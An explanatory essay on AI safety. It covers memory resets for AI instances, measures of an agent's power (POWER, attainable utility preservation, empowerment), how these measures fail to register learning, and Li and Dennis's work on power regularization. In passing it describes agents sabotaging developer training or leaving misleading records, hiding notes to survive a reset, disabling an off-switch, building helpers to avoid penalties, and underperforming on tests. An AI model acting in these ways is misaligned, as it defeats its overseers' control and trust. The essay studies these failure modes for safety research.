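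A developer could create the same mismatch by accident. Suppose it resets every instance after each task but chooses between two versions by how well customers' work goes over a month. One version tends to leave helpful comments in the customers' code. The instance that writes a comment gains nothing from it, but later instances of that version do better, so the developer keeps it. Such comments may be welcome, but the same selection would also favour a version that made customers' files hard for any other model to use. By analogy with context swapping, the developer could have each version work on files the other had left, so that neither benefited only from its own comments.

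Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a more recent essay from an AI safety organisation, develops the argument for language models. It argues that if a model could come to seek reward, it could just as plausibly come to seek other things that lead training to select it, such as influence once it is in use. The essay reasons about what training could favour, but has no experiment like Krueger and colleagues' to measure how often this happens.

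### What a reset costs

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) calls the loss of session information a fundamental limitation for systems that people expect to improve over time. The loss can be large for recurring work. In the bank experiment, a full reset would take Mistral Large from 23 solved tasks back to about 9. But notes misled models in some of the other experiments, and in such cases a reset could improve results.

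The cost depends on how often the resets happen. On the same 80% curve, a thousand jobs in a row cost about 15,900 if every lesson carries over. They cost about 33,000 with a reset after every hundred jobs, 63,000 with one after every ten, and 100,000 with one after every job. Real notes don't preserve every lesson, so these figures overstate what the wholesaler would lose. They still suggest that it could recover much of the loss by resetting less often, though each instance would then learn more.

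Separating instances also makes it harder for them to work together. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, private stores reduced success from nearly every run to none, although the researchers had designed the task so that neither agent could finish it alone. The loss might be small for independent orders. Complete separation would make it impossible for several agents to work on a shared software project, so the operator would have to choose which files they may exchange.

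Drexler's relaxed policy balances these drawbacks against the risks of keeping everything. The wholesaler could keep scripts that pass a test and short rules approved by staff, and erase the rest. Approving the rules would take staff time, and some useful lessons that are hard to state would be lost.

A reset can also change who benefits from the lessons that remain. Suppose the wholesaler erases its notes after every task, but the developer trains on the logs from those tasks. The wholesaler then faces the same mistakes every day, while the developer can learn from them and sell the improvement to all its customers.

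## How measures of an AI's own power count learned skill

A reset limits what an AI system can learn from its work. Alexander Turner, whose thesis on power-seeking was mentioned at the start, worked on a different safeguard. It leaves the agent free to act but reduces its reward whenever an action changes how much it could achieve. Skill affects what an agent can achieve, but the best-known measures of power generally give an agent the same score before and after it learns something, so a penalty based on them may not discourage learning on the job.

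### Three measures of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here s is the agent's current situation, or state, and R is a goal, written as a reward for being in each state. V*(s) is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over many possible goals. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

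Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either will pick the better one. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best behaviour for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown.

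Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns a similar idea into a penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent a main task and a list of side goals that nobody needs it to pursue. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q(i, s, a) − Q(i, s, ∅) |

Q(i, s, a) is how well the agent could do on side goal i if it took action a now and behaved optimally afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and the sum runs over all the side goals. The agent then tries to maximise

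R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is now the reward for the main task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Scale is typically the agent's total ability on the side goals if it does nothing, so the charge depends on what proportion of that ability changes.

The reasoning is that a harmful side effect usually interferes with many goals at once. In small grid worlds, agents had to reach a target without causing side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. The researchers chose the side goals at random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid such effects.

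AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If people were about to switch an agent off, hiding in the factory would leave it far more able to pursue its side goals than doing nothing would. If AUP penalized only losses, the agent could hide without penalty.

The third measure, *empowerment*, comes from information theory. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes:

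Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is a later observation, and I is the number of bits of information that each gives about the other. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. The agent can produce only two distinct effects, so its empowerment is one bit. If the measure assumed that the agent chose all 100 actions equally often, the result would be close to zero.

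The 2016 proposal to penalise an agent's influence used empowerment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object that empowerment depends too much on how one divides behaviour into actions. For instance, an agent can reach far fewer screens of the stock-control program in three actions if each action is a keystroke than if each is a menu command.

### Why learning doesn't change the score

All three measures are based on what an agent could do if it chose its actions perfectly. Turner, Smith and colleagues point out that some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They therefore define another version of POWER in an appendix, replacing the best possible behaviour for each goal with, informally, the best behaviour the agent knows about.

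They illustrate this with an agent that must first enter one of two rooms. In the first room, half the actions lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. In the second, one action leads to ending 3, one leads to ending 4, and an enormous number lead to ending 5. If each ending has a random value between 0 and 1, the two versions of POWER compare as follows.

| What the agent has learned | POWER, using what it knows | POWER, assuming optimal behaviour |
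|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| How to reach endings 1, 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| How to reach all five endings | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last column doesn't change because V* is calculated as if the agent had perfect skill from the start. The two versions can also differ on which actions count as power-seeking. If the agent behaves optimally, the second room is better because it offers three endings. An agent that can't find the two rare actions has more real choice in the first room, so a penalty based on optimal behaviour could apply when it enters the room where it can do less.

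Empowerment has the same limitation. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the measure depends only on how the agent could affect the world, even if it never does so. Recent definitions keep this feature. For example, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) holds the link between actions and observations fixed while varying the mix of actions. An instance that doesn't know how to reopen a closed order can still click the right buttons, so it has the same empowerment as one that knows how.

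A notes file would increase an agent's empowerment even if the notes were gibberish, because empowerment counts how many different observations the agent can produce. If an agent can fill a file with any 1,000 characters from a set of 32 and read them back, it can produce 32^1,000 different observations, or 5,000 bits. One could exclude the file by choosing what the agent observes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes such a choice in its definition, as a sensor that selects which parts of the future state matter. But this would exclude useful notes too.

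*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses on-policy empowerment, which depends on the agent's own behaviour. It can change as the agent learns, but more skill doesn't always raise it. An expert that always takes the one correct action in a given state has zero on-policy empowerment there, because its action carries no information about what happens next. A beginner trying actions at random may score higher.

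Turner once expected AUP to restrain learning. Posting as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong in 2018, he conjectured that it "steeply penalizes generic self-improvement". He thought an agent would make only the narrow improvements its task required, since a better method for one task would change its ability to achieve most other goals far less than a widely useful algorithm would.

The conjecture fits awkwardly with the formula in the same post, which also assumes that the agent takes the best available action at every later step. An agent that only became better at choosing actions would gain no power under that formula. The formula would count a physical improvement, such as faster hardware that let the agent do more in an hour. It might also count a new fact, because the 2018 version relies on the agent's own model of the world. Even a perfect reasoner could do more if it had a note containing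 a password that it could not otherwise find out.

### What a penalty would charge for learning

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent succeeds at a range of side tasks half the time. Working with notes raises this to 0.60, and if the developer trains on its sessions, the next version reaches 0.65. The penalty has a weight of 2, and for simplicity there is no scaling:

charge = 2 × | success after acting − success after doing nothing |

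Doing nothing leaves success at 0.50, assuming that no notes or retraining would then follow. For the measure based on optimal behaviour, suppose that a perfect agent would succeed at every task from the start.

| What happens after the task | Actual success | Charge based on actual success | Charge assuming optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reset erases everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Later instances use the notes | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 |
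| The developer retrains, and the successor doesn't count as the agent | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer retrains, and the successor counts as the agent | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0 |

The measure based on actual success can register learning, but calculating it requires testing the agent on the side tasks. An agent penalized for its measured ability would have a reason to do badly on the test. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. If the trick with closed orders helps with only one side task in a hundred, raising success on that task from 0.50 to 1, the average rises by 0.005 and the penalty is 0.01. If every side task involved the stock-control program, the same trick could bring a large penalty.

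### Which agent the penalty covers

Both retraining rows describe the same events, but the charge is 0 in one and 0.3 in the other, depending on whether version 5 counts as the same agent as version 4. That can't be determined mathematically.

The charge for the notes also depends on which instances count as the agent. If the agent is a single instance that ends with its task, it never uses the notes it leaves behind, and the charge is 0. The table's figure of 0.2 comes from counting later instances with access to the folder as the same agent. Whether the folder itself is part of the agent matters less, because AUP measures what an agent can do in its surroundings, and a useful file adds to that even if it is only a tool.

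Under a narrow boundary, an agent could pass all its lessons to a successor without penalty. In the 2018 post, TurnTrout argued that AUP would prevent this. The penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, so creating a powerful successor should count about as much as being one. That seems right when the successor would pursue the first agent's goals on request, but it is less clear when the successor is built for the developer's own purposes.

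A boundary that includes the successor creates a different problem. Version 4 doesn't decide whether the developer trains on its sessions. If it still receives a penalty of 0.3 when that training succeeds, it can reduce the penalty by making its sessions less useful, for example by working badly or leaving misleading records. The penalty is meant to keep the agent under control, but it would then reward the agent for interfering with the developer's training.

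### What would have happened anyway

AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. This keeps the agent from being penalized for changes it didn't cause, but it can also leave learning out of the calculation.

Suppose that other instances are filling the wholesaler's folder with notes. Tomorrow's success rate will be 0.60 whether or not this instance does any work, so the difference and the penalty are both zero. Similarly, if retraining on a million sessions raises the success rate by 0.15 and each session contributes equally, leaving out one session changes the result by 0.00000015. Each instance's penalty would be about 0.0000003, even though the instances' combined work produced a much better model. To cover the whole improvement, the penalty would have to compare the result with what would have happened if every instance had done nothing.

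Even an agent that learns during the experiment isn't penalized for learning. In *Conservative Agency*, the agents' estimates of Q improve with practice, but the penalty compares two actions using the same estimates at the same moment. If an agent's estimates were much better on Friday than on Monday, no single comparison would include the improvement.

The length of the comparison also matters. In one of the grid worlds, an agent could disable its off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose its only side goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 reward per step, with γ at 0.996. If it disables the switch at once, its expected total is 250. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its expected total is 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would give 250. The simplest version of AUP failed the off-switch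 test for this reason.

An instance that can write a note now or a minute later is in the same position. If the calculation assumes the instance would write the note at the next step anyway, writing it now adds almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested comparing the results after several steps of inaction, and their planning agents looked up to nine steps ahead. The comparison might have to cover months to capture the effects of retraining.

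The same baseline could help protect a reset. Suppose the wholesaler's software erases all notes every night. If an instance does nothing, later success returns to 0.50, but if it hides a copy, later success stays at 0.60. A penalty based on actual success is 0.2 for hiding the copy and zero for letting the reset happen. The version that assumes optimal behaviour does not penalise hiding the copy, because a perfect agent would not need the notes.

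### Charging an agent for becoming better at its own goal

Any measure of power based on a list of side goals can miss some gains in power. A commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined an agent that builds a powerful helper to pursue its real goal. The helper would switch to a listed side goal if the agent asked, so the agent's measured ability on that goal need not change, even though its ability to pursue its real goal has grown enormously.

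Turner's response was to drop the side goals and charge the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He reasoned that an agent normally seeks power because power helps it get what it wants. If the penalty cancels that benefit, the agent has no reason to seek power, and nobody has to describe human values to it. In simplified form, the charge is

λ × max( V*(after acting) − V*(after doing nothing), 0 )

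where V* now refers only to the agent's main goal. Only gains count, so an agent can use up an opportunity without paying for the loss. The formula also ignores the immediate reward for an action. The agent may therefore collect the reward for finishing an order, but pays if the same action leaves it better able to collect rewards later.

Turner also answered another possible gap, that the agent is actually trying to maximise its reward after the penalty. He pointed out that the penalty can only reduce the total, so limiting the most the agent could achieve without the penalty also limits the most it can achieve with it.

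Because V* assumes optimal behaviour, this version does not penalise practice. But replacing V* with actual success would penalise the agent for getting better at the job it is supposed to do. If the notes raised its success at processing orders from 0.70 to 0.90, a weight of 2 would give a penalty of 0.4. The version with side goals would give a much smaller penalty for a skill that helps only with orders.

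Such penalties can discourage useful work. Suppose that an order is worth 0.15 to the agent and saving the resulting notes carries a penalty of 0.2. The agent does better if it refuses the order, or completes it and saves nothing. With a penalty weight below 1.5, it would complete the order and keep the notes, but the penalty would also be weaker against dangerous gains. Another commenter on the 2018 post doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and noted that a penalty that blocked every action would meet almost all of Turner's stated requirements. The commenter thought it would be hard for any measure to avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work.

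Penalising the agent's own goal doesn't remove every loophole either. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a helper and then do nothing itself. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the agent would incur no further penalty while the helper carried out its plans. Turner acknowledged that his other improvements had not fixed this problem, though he did not think it was necessarily fatal.

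Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object to AUP on more practical grounds. It requires optimal Q-values, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often something will go wrong. Their own method replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. A measured success rate could in principle be one of those scores. The method also adjusts the weight after each action:

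λ(new) = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that people are willing to accept, and η is a step size. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful outcome and less cautious after a safe one. This may suit an agent that learns, because λ rises in response to harm, not skill. But λ rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

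### Turner's later doubts

Turner became less hopeful about such penalties as a way to control very advanced AI. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that even if a knob could limit an AI's impact, companies would face competitive pressure to turn it up, and one company that turned it too far could do great damage. He also thought that AUP didn't address whether an AI would learn the objective its developers intended, and he doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about a safe AI.

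*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* warns that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that its theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to a much wider class of decision-making procedures, so the argument for power-seeking no longer depends on agents being optimal. The extension concerns what agents tend to do and doesn't make the original POWER formula sensitive to skill. Accounting for skill still requires the version of the formula in the appendix.

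Like Drexler, Turner later warned against confusing the reward used in training with the AI's own goal, which may be quite different. Subtracting a power penalty from the reward might therefore make a model behave modestly in training without giving it a lasting aversion to power. The penalty would also leave the developer free to use everything the model learned in training.

### Measuring power over someone else

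In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities when people mostly worry about losing their own. If a robot breaks someone's vase, for example, that person can no longer put it on the table. Turner replied that the robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, their loss is limited. This reply covers accidents better than the case of an AI that works perfectly for a company with too much power.

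Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power between two parties instead. They define player j's power over player i as

power = i's expected reward − i's expected reward if j does its worst for one step

All players behave as they actually do except during that one step, so the result can change as they learn. In one example game, a player earns 3 by cooperating, but the other player can reduce this to 0. A safer move earns 2 whatever the other player does. With a penalty of λ times the other player's power, cooperation is worth 3 − 3λ, so the safer move is better when λ is above 1/3.

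Li and Dennis also tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where two agents make soup. Sharing a central pot is faster, but either agent can ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They trained agents with a power penalty weighted at 0.25. In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and the power penalty was weighted at 0.0001. The table shows averages over five trials for the more reliable of their two methods.

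| Kitchen | Training | Reward for the task | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary | With power penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | Task only | 104.7 | about 140,000 and 242,000 |
| Explosive | With power penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In both kitchens the agents gave up about a tenth of their reward, and in the explosive one this removed nearly all the risk. The penalty applied to how much each agent depended on the other, so an agent could become a better cook without being penalized. These were two small agents in a simple game, where the researchers could replay a situation to see what a hostile move would do. Finding the worst thing a real partner could do would be much harder.

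This approach could also apply to the developer, although Li and Dennis didn't test it that way. Suppose version 5 saves the wholesaler 20 hours a week. If the lessons about the stock-control program are also in the wholesaler's own folder, a competitor's model could save 16 hours, so the developer can take away 4 hours a week by withdrawing its model. If the lessons are only in version 5's weights, a competitor's model might save 8 hours, so the developer can take away 12.

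AUP might not penalize the AI in either case. The developer's power over the wholesaler would have tripled, and a penalty on the AI's own power would not have discouraged any of that increase.
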